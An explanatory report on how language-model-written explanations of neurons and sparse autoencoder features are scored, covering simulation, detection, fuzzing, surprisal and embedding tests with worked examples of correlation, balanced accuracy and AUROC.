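# Simulation and detection scoring of language-model-written neuron and feature explanations

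## Neurons, features and the explanations written for them

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe in ordinary words what the inner parts of a neural network respond to. One model reads texts that activated a part of the network and writes a short description. A second model then tries to predict from the description alone where that part will be active in other texts. The more closely the predictions match the part's actual activity, the higher the description scores.

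### Neurons and activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that it passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. The feed-forward part multiplies the token's list of numbers by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries between the two multiplications are the neurons. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron this way and counts it as firing on a token when its value there is positive.

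That value is the neuron's activation, and the neuron has one for every token the model reads. Because attention has already mixed in the context, the same word can produce a high activation in one sentence and none in another.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. A neuron in a well-known image model responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A one-line description of such a neuron will either leave out most of its behaviour or be too vague to predict anything.

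The superposition hypothesis is the usual account of why this happens. A layer with 512 neurons has only 512 dimensions, but text contains far more than 512 things that are useful to represent. Most of them are rare and few occur together, so the network can represent each with its own combination of neurons, with only a little interference. Any single neuron is then part of many combinations.

Mixing can lower the loss even without that crowding. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training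 lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that mixes two unrelated contexts.

### Sparse autoencoders and their features

If concepts correspond to combinations of neurons, one can try to recover the combinations. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few ingredients drawn from a long list. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, the input is the vector x of a layer's activations on one token, and the SAE computes

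c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x′ = Mᵀc = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, b is a learned offset, and the rows f₁, f₂, … of the matrix M are directions in the layer's activation space. Training adjusts M and b to make this sum small:

‖x − x′‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second is the total size of the coefficients in c, multiplied by a constant α, and it pushes most of them to exactly zero. Each position in c is a feature, and its coefficient on a given token is the feature's activation on that token.

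There are usually more features than neurons. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features, depending on the run. One of these features is active on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25% where the feature is weakly active and 98% where it is strongly active. No neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way. When the researchers checked the 20 examples that most strongly activated each neuron, they found Arabic in only one example across all the neurons.

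Features are not guaranteed to be this clean. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) also points out that a feature is a learned approximation to something in the model, whereas a neuron is part of the model itself. When an explanation doesn't match its feature, either may therefore be at fault. Neurons and features can still be tested in the same way, because each has one activation per token. The word "unit" covers both.

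### The explain-and-score loop

The loop involves three networks. The subject model is the one under study, the explainer writes the explanations, and the scorer makes the predictions. The explainer and scorer may be the same model. Bricken and colleagues used Anthropic's language model, Claude, for both.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a typical pipeline. They first ran the subject model over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded the activations of every feature. Then, for each feature, they showed the explainer 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which the feature was active, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. For one feature, the excerpts included "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the explanation began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional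 movement or change". Finally, they gave the scorer this explanation and new excerpts. It had to identify that the feature was active in "We needed to go back-to" and inactive in a snippet about a baritone.

The last step varies by method. In simulation, the scorer estimates an activation for every token. In detection, it predicts which whole excerpts activate the unit, and in fuzzing, it checks whether the tokens marked in an excerpt fit the explanation. In every case, the scorer should get its information about the unit only from the explanation. Bricken and colleagues designed their test so that the scorer received none of the unit's true activations.

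Explanations need to be tested because their wording gives little evidence of their accuracy. An explainer produces a fluent answer whether or not it has found a pattern. Cunningham and colleagues print the explanations for the first five features of one SAE, in arbitrary order, and score each one, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

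Reading the underlying texts would help, but there are too many units for people to do this for each one. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of its 2019 language model, and reported that the vast majority scored poorly. SAEs can have millions of features. Generating explanations for a million of them cost about $200 in Paulo and colleagues' setup. By contrast, *Towards Monosemanticity* had one annotator check 162 features and neurons, and described the work as laborious.

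Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record the activation of every neuron at once, on any input they like. Automatic checking is inexpensive because these recordings provide the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. The main expense is running the scorer.

The loop dates from May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 both to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL and to simulate them. Within five months, Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues had applied it to SAE features. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI introduced detection and fuzzing as cheaper tests, and put the cost of interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300, compared with roughly $200,000 using earlier methods. More recent work examines the tests themselves.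 Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that SAEs trained on networks with random weights often score about as well as SAEs trained on trained networks. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much scores change when only the testing procedure changes. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, showed that simple rules can answer many stored test items correctly without access to the explanation.

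### What a score measures

A score measures how well one explanation lets one scorer predict one unit's activations on one set of texts, and changing any of the four can change the score. EleutherAI gave the same explanations to scorers of different sizes and got different scores. Van der Ben and colleagues kept the scorer fixed and varied the body of text, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE did. A score of 0.7 therefore means little unless the reader knows how the test was set up. It also doesn't measure how the unit affects the subject model's output, which requires a different kind of experiment.

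Predictions can be scored with five measures, four of which suit tests with yes-or-no answers. For example, suppose a test has 20 excerpts and the unit is active in 10 of them. The scorer uses the explanation to predict that the unit is active in 8 excerpts, and it is right about 6 of those.

| | Unit active | Unit silent |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer picks the excerpt | 6 | 2 |
| Scorer passes it over | 4 | 8 |

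**Precision** is the share of the picked excerpts that do activate the unit: 6 of 8, or 0.75.

**Recall** is the share of the activating excerpts that the scorer picked: 6 of 10, or 0.60.

**Balanced accuracy** is the average of the scorer's success rates on activating and silent excerpts. The scorer was right on 6 of the 10 activating excerpts and 8 of the 10 silent ones, so its balanced accuracy is (0.60 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.70. A scorer that picks every excerpt gets 1 on the activating ones and 0 on the silent ones, for an average of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

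Unlike balanced accuracy, precision depends on the proportion of activating excerpts in the test. Suppose the scorer has the same success rates on a test with 10 activating excerpts and 1,000 non-activating ones. It correctly picks 6 of the activating excerpts and wrongly picks 200 of the others. Balanced accuracy is still 0.70, but precision drops to 0.03. This mix is closer to real text, where most units are inactive most of the time.

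**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is used when the scorer gives each excerpt a graded rating, such as a probability. It is the probability that a randomly chosen activating excerpt gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen silent one, with ties counting half. Chance is again 0.5. If the ratings are only yes or no, AUROC equals balanced accuracy. In the example, there are 100 pairs of an activating and a silent excerpt. The scorer rates the activating excerpt higher in 48 pairs and ties in 44, so AUROC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70. For detection results, EleutherAI used balanced accuracy, and van der Ben and colleagues used AUROC.

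**Pearson correlation** is the measure for simulation, where the scorer predicts a number for each token. Write aₜ for the true activation on token t, pₜ for the predicted one, and ā and p̄ for their averages over all the tokens in the test. Then

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √[ Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(pₜ − p̄)² ]

The correlation lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means no linear relation. If the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 6 and 2 and the predictions are 0, 2, 8 and 2, the correlation is 28 / √(24 × 36), or 0.95. Doubling every prediction, or adding 5 to each, would leave it unchanged, so the scorer has to get the pattern right but not the scale. If a scorer predicts the same number everywhere, the correlation is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Bricken and colleagues, who used a rank-based correlation, scored such cases as zero.

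Precision and recall swap depending on which side counts as the prediction. In this report, the explanation is the predictor and the unit's recorded activity is the truth. EleutherAI uses the terms this way, as does *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), an early audit of OpenAI's explanations. Bricken and colleagues instead treat the feature as a detector of the context. Their "specificity" for the Arabic feature is the share of its active tokens that are Arabic, the 81% given earlier. With "Arabic script" as the explanation, that is a recall of 0.81. Their "sensitivity", the share of Arabic tokens on which the feature is active, is precision. The "feature sensitivity" of Tian and colleagues also corresponds to precision. It is the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to its known activating examples, which a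 language model generates without using a written explanation. Copying these figures without swapping the terms would make an explanation that covers too much look like one that covers too little.

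## Simulation: predicting activations token by token

Simulation is the oldest of the three tests. It is also the most demanding, because the scorer has to predict an activation for every token. William Saunders, who co-wrote the 2023 OpenAI study by Bills and colleagues, came up with it. Later researchers have changed the models, the texts and the method of reading out predictions, but they have mostly kept the same steps in the same order.

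### From recorded activations to an explanation

The procedure starts by running the subject model over a large body of text and recording the neuron's activation on every token. According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, the text consists of 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the subject model's training data. The program ranks the excerpts by their highest single-token activation and passes the top few to the explainer. Lee and colleagues say it passes five, while Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, say it passes 20 out of 50,000. Cunningham and colleagues, who copied the procedure for SAE features, collected the top 20 and showed the explainer five of them, which may be where the two figures come from.

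Raw activations are in arbitrary units, so one neuron may peak at 4 and another at 40. Before a language model reads them, the program rescales them to whole numbers from 0 to 10, where 10 is the largest activation in the examples. If the largest is 4.2, an activation of 2.1 becomes 5.

Negative activations become 0, so the explanation can't cover them. This matters for newer models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose neurons can have strongly negative activations as well as strongly positive ones. One of its neurons has its highest activations on texts about the east coast or the eastern Sierra and its most negative ones on texts about the Pacific Northwest. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses separate explanations for positive and negative activations.

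The explainer reads each excerpt as a list with one token per line, followed by a tab and the token's rescaled activation. Many neurons are inactive on most tokens, so their lists are nearly all zeros. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for neurons active on fewer than 20% of tokens, the prompt was changed to include only the tokens with non-zero activations.

The list format is long and hard to read. Lee and colleagues replaced it with the plain text of each excerpt followed by its most strongly activating tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. The average simulation score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, but the format made no significant difference with GPT-4. Choi and colleagues also got higher scores by marking the strongly activating tokens in running text than by listing token-number pairs.

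### How the simulator makes a prediction

The simulator receives the explanation and a new excerpt, but not the neuron's activations on that excerpt. Its prompt opens with a short instruction, including a hint that most activations will be 0. Worked examples from other neurons follow, each with an explanation and a list of tokens and their activations. The prompt ends with the explanation being tested and the new excerpt's tokens, with "unknown" in place of each activation.

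In the original version, the simulator reads a text without generating any. Like any language model, it computes a probability at every position for each token that could come next. Just before each "unknown", these include the probabilities of the integers from 0 to 10. The worked examples also begin with "unknown" and switch to numbers partway through, so a number is plausible in every slot.

The program looks at the 15 most probable tokens for a slot, keeps the numbers among them and scales their probabilities to add up to 1. The prediction is the expected value:

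p = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 10 × P(10)

Suppose the simulator assigns a probability of 0.5 to an activation of 0, 0.2 to 6 and 0.3 to 8. The prediction is the weighted average, 0 + 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6. Using the single most likely number would give 0, the same prediction as for a token where the simulator assigns 0 a probability of 1. Averaging keeps these two cases distinct, which can improve the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

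### All tokens at once or one at a time

Putting "unknown" in every activation slot lets the simulator predict activations for a whole excerpt in one pass. No prediction depends on an earlier one, because the earlier slots also hold "unknown". The simulator processes text from left to right, so its prediction for a token uses only the text up to that token, just as the subject model's activation did.

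The drawback is that the service running the simulator has to return the model's log-probabilities for tokens in the prompt. When Lee and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI's public interface didn't provide token probabilities for GPT-4, so they used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator. Choi and colleagues note that the need for log-probabilities rules out most proprietary models.

The alternative is to send a separate prompt for each token. Each prompt contains the explanation, the text up to the token and a request for one number. The simulator generates a single token, and the program again takes an expected value, this time over the probabilities for that generated token. This method doesn't need log-probabilities for the prompt, but an excerpt of 64 tokens takes 64 prompts, each with its own copy of the worked examples.

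Some versions don't use probabilities and instead have the simulator write out its predictions. In one version, OpenAI has it copy the list of tokens and add a number to each. *sae auto interp*, an early release of EleutherAI's scoring code, adapted OpenAI's simulator and left out the log-probabilities. Van der Ben and colleagues had Google's Gemini Flash return only a list of numbers between 0 and 10. They describe these as token-level predictions, but in the prompt they asked how strongly the feature would activate "on each text", so anyone who reuses the prompt should check what each number refers to.

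| Read-out | Calls per 64-token excerpt | What the service must return | What a prediction can draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 | Log-probabilities for the prompt | Text up to the token |
| One token at a time | 64 | Log-probabilities for one generated token | Text up to the token |
| Copied list with numbers | 1, with a long answer | Text only | The whole excerpt and the numbers already written |

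Showing the simulator the text after each token may not matter much. Chen tested this with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. On 100 GPT-2 XL neurons, Jev scored 0.185 when given the whole excerpt and 0.182 when given only the text up to each token.

Technical failures can lower a score even if the explanation is good. In OpenAI's copied-list version, one mistake in copying the tokens sets every prediction for that excerpt to 0. In the all-at-once version, a token that contains a line break can merge with the line breaks of the list, which also sets its prediction to 0. Chen ran the all-at-once method on an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and at first requested the 20 most probable tokens for each slot. In 21 of 100 trial excerpts, at least one slot had no number among the 20, and the whole excerpt failed. With the 100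 most probable tokens, 88 of 11,590 excerpts still failed, and Chen dropped them instead of filling in zeros. Reading an open model's output for the eleven number tokens directly avoids this problem. With any of these methods, it helps to report the number of failures with the score.

### From predictions to a score

The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations, with the true ones in their original units. Take one excerpt of eight tokens:

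| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Prediction | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Both rows have an average of 2. The products of the deviations from that average add up to 68, the squared deviations of the true activations to 98 and those of the predictions to 64. The correlation is

r = 68 / √(98 × 64) = 0.86

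Doubling every prediction gives 136 / √(98 × 256), which is still 0.86. This scale invariance suits the test, because the simulator has no information about the neuron's units.

OpenAI's procedure also calibrates the predictions, using a fitted straight line to convert them into the neuron's units. Chen proves that this leaves the correlation unchanged as long as the line slopes upward. A curved conversion changes the correlation, so if the true activations are 0, 1 and 2 and the predictions match them exactly, squaring the predictions lowers it from 1 to 0.96. Scale matters when someone puts the simulated activations back into the subject model, as EleutherAI set out to do with SAE features.

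Some errors in the example lower the correlation more than others. Without the mistaken 4 on token 5, the correlation would be 0.975. If the simulator predicted only the 8 on token 3, missing the activation on token 7, it would be 0.76. If the simulator kept the table's predictions for tokens 3 and 7 but predicted a 10 on token 5, it would be 0.52. A large false positive lowers the correlation more here than missing one of the two activations, because the correlation uses squared deviations and a 10 among zeros has a very large one.

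A real test has several excerpts, and OpenAI's method pools them: it computes one correlation over all the tokens together. This isn't the same as computing a correlation for each excerpt and averaging. Suppose a test has two excerpts of four tokens:

| | True activations | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpt A | 0, 0, 9, 0 | 0, 0, 8, 0 |
| Excerpt B | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 |

The correlation is 1 for A and undefined for B, where the true activations don't vary. An average that skips B would be 1, despite the false alarm. The pooled correlation is 0.77. Pooling also raises the score when the simulator predicts which excerpts have more activity, even if it can't find the right tokens within them.

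*NeuronScope* (2026), a method for explaining polysemantic neurons, still uses the pooled Pearson score. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead computes a correlation within each text and averages over texts, so the pooled and averaged scores shouldn't be compared directly.

### Rank correlation

*Towards Monosemanticity* used Spearman's rank correlation instead of Pearson's. Spearman's method replaces each number with its position in the sorted order, gives tied numbers their average position, and computes the Pearson correlation of the positions. In the eight-token example, the result is 0.82, or 0.59 if the simulator predicts a 10 on token 5. This false alarm lowers Spearman's correlation less than Pearson's because a 10 is only one place above an 8.

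Rank correlation can be misleadingly low for units that are rarely active, because a simulator's expected values are seldom exactly 0. On tokens where the unit is silent, the simulator may predict 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03, and these meaningless differences still affect the ranking. Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 640 tokens and exactly 0 on the rest. If a simulator ranks the ten active tokens first and in the right order, but predicts a slightly different value for each silent token, its rank correlation is only 0.21. Rounding the predictions so that the silent tokens tie at 0 would raise it to 1.

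The choice of measure can affect which simulator looks better. Chen compared Jev with GPT-4's published simulations on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. Jev had a higher pooled Pearson correlation (0.197 against 0.160) but a slightly lower rank correlation (0.074 against 0.083), though the difference in rank correlation just missed statistical significance.

### The version for SAE features

Cunningham and colleagues describe their version in enough detail to repeat:

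1. Take one fragment of 64 tokens from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Record the feature's activation on every token and rescale to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Skip the feature if its activation varies in fewer than 20 of the fragments.
3. Find the 20 fragments with the highest activations. Give five of them to GPT-4, with the rescaled activations, and ask for an explanation.
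4. Have GPT-3.5 simulate the feature on ten other fragments, five with high activations and five random ones in which the activation varies.
5. Correlate the simulated and true activations.

Like Lee and colleagues, they used GPT-3.5 in step 4 because OpenAI's public interface returned log-probabilities for it but not for GPT-4. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the 2023 OpenAI study found that larger models simulate better, though none matched people. A weaker simulator such as GPT-3.5 can therefore give a correct explanation a low score.

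The random fragments in step 4 must show some variation in the feature's activation, which excludes any fragment where the feature is inactive throughout. The "random" half of this test is therefore a random sample of texts that activate the feature on at least one token.

### Why tests mix top and random excerpts

Cunningham and colleagues say that testing an explanation on random text alone would be preferable with a large enough sample, but their test had only 640 tokens per feature. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000, a random sample of 640 tokens will contain 0.064 active ones on average. Assuming activations are independent, there is a 94% chance that the sample contains none, in which case the correlation is undefined. Getting ten active tokens on average would require 100,000 tokens, or about 1,560 excerpts, for every explanation.

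Top-and-random sampling avoids this problem. The top excerpts guarantee that the unit is active somewhere in the test, and the random ones add more ordinary text. Choi and colleagues, who used 20 top excerpts and five random ones, also use the random ones to penalise broad explanations. A simulator given a broad explanation should predict activity in the random texts too, and lose points when there is none. However, five excerpts penalise broad explanations only lightly, and they often still score well.

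Atkinson and Feucht explain that OpenAI also had polysemantic neurons in mind. Such a neuron may respond mainly to one thing when strongly active and to various others when weakly active, so no short explanation will predict its activations well on random text. Top-and-random scores at least test whether the explanation fits the strong activations. OpenAI takes a score of 0.8 to mean only that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior".

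Scores from random samples alone are a useful second figure. Cunningham and colleagues computed them as a check and got much lower values, but SAE features still scored above the alternatives they tested, especially in the early layers. They expect small random samples to underestimate the true correlation, because the samples are likely to miss a feature's few strong activations.

### Trained simulators

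Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce wanted to explain all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, choosing the best of 25 candidate explanations for each. For one neuron, the explanation "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, "tokens with specific capitalized letters" scored 0.28, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

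Prompting a model to simulate was too slow for this. Only a large model does the task well from a prompt, and the worked examples, tabs and "unknown" entries make the prompt long. In October 2024 the group published a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they had fine-tuned as a simulator. It takes only the explanation and the text as input, and at each token it predicts an activation from 0 to 10 instead of the next word.

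Ideally the training data would pair true activations with accurate explanations, but accurate explanations were what the project was missing. The group got around this in two rounds:

- **First simulator.** They took about 2,100 neurons and paired each excerpt with a random explanation from the neuron's candidates, good or bad. This gave roughly 105,000 training examples.
- **Second simulator.** They took 2,000 new neurons, used the first simulator to find the best candidate for each, and trained on those pairs only.

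The second simulator then chose the explanations for the whole model. Simulation took 2,891 GPU-hours and cost $5,174, or about one cent per neuron.

Trained simulators give higher scores than prompted ones. On the best automatic explanations for 100 neurons, the trained simulator gave an average score of 0.61, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with OpenAI's prompting method gave 0.38. The explanations were the same, so a 0.6 from a trained simulator doesn't indicate better explanations than a 0.4 from a prompted one. Choi and colleagues also compared the automatic explanations with a human expert's, and the automatic ones scored slightly higher with both simulators. The expert's explanations averaged 0.55 with the trained simulator and 0.34 with the prompted one.

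That agreement matters because the trained simulator had learned from explanations in the same style as the automatic ones and might have scored them too highly. Choi and colleagues also warn that, during training, a simulator can learn links between wordings and activations that make no sense to a person, and will then give higher scores to explanations that people find less useful. Scoring a sample of the explanations with a prompted model, as they did, is a reasonable precaution.

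Li and colleagues trained a successor simulator for the features of Llama-3.1-8B, using the explanations on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. Transluce has released it, but it only runs with the lab's code. The group used it to grade explainers trained to reproduce the Neuronpedia explanations directly from a feature's direction, without example texts. The best of these scored 0.456 on average, against 0.433 for the Neuronpedia explanations. The trained explainers may have smoothed out errors in their training data. Their wording may also just suit the simulator, and we can't tell these effects apart from the score.

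A trained simulator can also learn patterns specific to the test set. Chen trained a small text encoder, with 22.7 million parameters, on stored examples for 360 features, and it scored 0.526 on 100 other features. The same encoder trained without explanations scored 0.438, most likely because nearly all the stored examples have the strongest activation at their centre. On ordinary text cut at random points, the encoder trained with explanations scored 0.193.

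Jev is a different kind of successor because it needs neither worked examples nor training for the task. Chen asked it one question per token, with ten possible answers from "nothing to do with the description" to "the strongest possible instance of the description", and used the expected level as the prediction. Two open models of this type predicted activations no better with the right explanation than with one from another feature.

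For images, the simulator must be able to compare a picture with a text. *LINE* (2026) uses SigLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a caption, and correlates its ratings with the neuron's activations over a set of photographs, with one number per image. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) keeps the token-level test for models that process both text and images. GPT-4o predicts the activations on text tokens, and a separate simulator predicts them on image patches.

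## Detection and fuzzing: picking out activating examples

### Explanations as yes-or-no classifiers

Simulation involves predicting an activation for every token, and for an SAE feature nearly all the correct values are 0. Paulo and colleagues estimate that activating examples make up less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for a feature. They conclude that most of the task is distinguishing text that activates the feature from text that doesn't. On this view, an explanation is a binary classifier, and a good one correctly predicts whether a piece of text activates the feature.

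This ignores how strongly the feature is active, and a short calculation gives an idea of the loss. Suppose a feature is active on a small share of tokens, and its activations there have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Take a predictor that outputs μ wherever the feature is active and 0 everywhere else. It accounts for roughly this share of the variance in the true activations:

μ² / (μ² + σ²)

If σ is half of μ, the share is 0.8, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.89. If σ equals μ, the share is 0.5. The argument therefore works best for features whose activations cluster around a typical value, and less well for those with many weak activations and a few very strong ones. It is also weaker for units that are often active. If a unit is active on half of all tokens and σ is half of μ, the share drops from 0.8 to 0.67.

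Paulo and colleagues developed four tests based on this view: detection, fuzzing, surprisal scoring and embedding scoring. They added a fifth, intervention scoring, to test explanations of a feature's effects on the model's output.

### Detection

In detection, the scorer judges whole excerpts and doesn't have to find the token responsible. The steps are:

1. Run the subject model over a body of text and label each excerpt. In the definition that *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives, the label is 1 if the feature's activation is above zero on any token, and 0 otherwise.
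2. Draw the test items. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating excerpts, spread over the feature's range of activation strengths, and 100 random non-activating ones.
3. Shuffle the excerpts and send them to the scorer five at a time, with nothing marked. Each prompt also contains instructions, a few worked examples and the explanation.
4. Have the scorer reply with a list of five digits, such as 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, where 1 means that the excerpt fits the explanation.
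5. Compare the digits with the labels.

With 200 excerpts, this takes 40 calls per feature. Under the labelling rule in step 1, an excerpt with one barely positive activation counts as much as one with the feature's highest activation. Some versions set a minimum activation instead.

The published detection prompt needs editing before reuse. It instructs the scorer to return 1 if the sentence is "correctly labeled", but only fuzzing excerpts have labels. One worked example is also inconsistent. Its explanation is about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position", yet the answer given is 1 for an excerpt about tackles and guards and 0 for one about a defensive end.

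### Fuzzing

In fuzzing, double angle brackets enclose the marked tokens, and the prompt defines an excerpt as correct only if every marked token fits the explanation. As in detection, the scorer gets five shuffled excerpts per call and replies with a list of ones and zeros.

In the positive examples, the marks are on tokens where the feature is active. The negative examples have two designs, which test different things.

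In the first version of fuzzing, from July 2024, EleutherAI made the incorrect items from activating excerpts. For each tenth of the activation range, it took seven excerpts, marked five correctly and marked tokens that did not activate the feature in the other two. The number of wrong marks matched the average number of marks across the examples. This gave 50 correct items and 20 incorrect ones. The incorrect items are on the right topic, so the scorer can reject them only on the basis of which words are marked. EleutherAI inspected the results manually, found that the scorer failed badly on these items, and suspected that the task was too hard.

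In the other design, the negatives are excerpts in which the feature is inactive throughout, with random tokens marked. Neuronpedia's fuzzing score, *eleuther_fuzz*, works this way. The scorer can reject many of these negatives because the whole excerpt is off topic, regardless of which tokens are marked. This makes the task easier and the score a less specific measure of whether the explanation picks out the right tokens. Fuzzing scores are therefore comparable only if their negatives come from the same design. Chen showed that the marks can also reveal the answer without the explanation.

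### From answers to a score

Both tests usually use balanced accuracy as the score. Suppose that in a detection test the scorer labels 78 of 100 activating excerpts and 12 of 100 non-activating ones as activating. It has correctly classified 0.78 of the activating excerpts and 0.88 of the others, so the score is (0.78 + 0.88) / 2 = 0.83.

Plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy when there are equal numbers of positives and negatives, as in this example, where 166 of 200 answers are right. The two can differ when the numbers are unequal. In EleutherAI's first version, which had 50 positives and 20 negatives, a scorer that always said yes would have had an accuracy of 0.71 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

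AUROC needs a graded answer, and the scorer's token probabilities can supply one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) asks a yes-or-no question about each excerpt and uses the log odds:

rating = ln [ P(Yes) / P(No) ]

A scorer that gives Yes a probability of 0.9 and No a probability of 0.1 produces a rating of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The study computes the AUROC of these ratings over up to 50 activating and 50 inactive excerpts per feature. It uses two open models from different companies, and each tests the explanations the other wrote.

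AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it doesn't penalise a scorer whose ratings are too low overall. Suppose the scorer gives two activating excerpts probabilities of 0.40 and 0.45, and two silent ones 0.10 and 0.20. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classifies all four as silent, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. Its AUROC is 1, because both activating excerpts rank above both silent ones. In practice, when Chen ran detection on 50 GPT-2 features with Jev, the balanced accuracy was 0.803 and the AUROC 0.893. With explanations taken from other features, both fell to about 0.5.

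You can't always tell from the name of a measure whether the scorer gave binary answers or graded ratings. Van der Ben and colleagues report their detection results as AUROC but describe the scorer's answers as binary. If the answers were binary, their figures are balanced accuracies and shouldn't be compared with an AUROC from graded ratings.

### Why the two tests disagree

Suppose a feature activates on "the" only before a river's name, as in "the Thames", and the explainer describes it as "the word *the*". In fuzzing, each activating excerpt has "the" marked, and the scorer correctly accepts it. Each negative has a random token marked. If "the" makes up one token in twenty, the scorer wrongly accepts only 5% of the negatives. The balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.95) / 2, or about 0.98.

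In detection, the scorer again accepts every activating excerpt, since they all contain "the". If the word is placed at random and each excerpt has 32 tokens, 81% of the non-activating excerpts also contain it at least once. The scorer accepts those too, so the balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.19) / 2, or about 0.60.

The explanation "passages about rivers" would score well in detection, because few random excerpts mention a river. It would score poorly in fuzzing, where the marked word is "the" and a scorer that follows the strict rule will reject it as not being about rivers. A large gap between the two scores therefore suggests whether the explanation is missing the token or its context.

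Paulo and colleagues found an explanation for a feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, that scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than chance. The explanation was about verbs that "link a subject to additional information", often in formal writing, and the feature was active on phrases such as "is needed" and "is technically correct". The scorer recognised the verbs when they were marked. Without marks, it rejected many of the activating sentences and accepted sentences that contained a linking verb but didn't activate the feature.

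Fuzzing and simulation scores can also differ, even though both methods work on tokens. Another feature in the same layer had an explanation about web links with query parameters, the part of an address that requests particular data or actions. The explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer only had to tell marked pieces of a link from marked pieces of something else. In simulation, it had to predict which parts of the link the feature was active on, which the explanation doesn't specify.

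### Surprisal and embedding scoring

The other two tests each calculate a number for every excerpt instead of asking the scorer a question. The score is the AUROC of those numbers.

Surprisal scoring measures whether the explanation makes the excerpt easier to predict. The scorer is a base model, one trained only to continue text. It computes the probability of the excerpt x twice, after the explanation z and after a fixed stand-in z₀, "Various unrelated sentences":

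information value = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

If the log-probability of an excerpt is −80 after the explanation and −86 after the stand-in, the information value is 6. A good explanation should produce higher values on activating excerpts than on non-activating ones. Subtracting the log-probability after the stand-in corrects for texts that are easy to predict whatever comes before them.

Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The program embeds each excerpt as a vector e, and embeds the explanation, with an instruction to retrieve related sentences, as a vector q. The number for each excerpt is the cosine similarity:

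similarity = q · e / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

Paulo and colleagues used an embedding model with 400 million parameters, and one with 7 billion gave similar scores.

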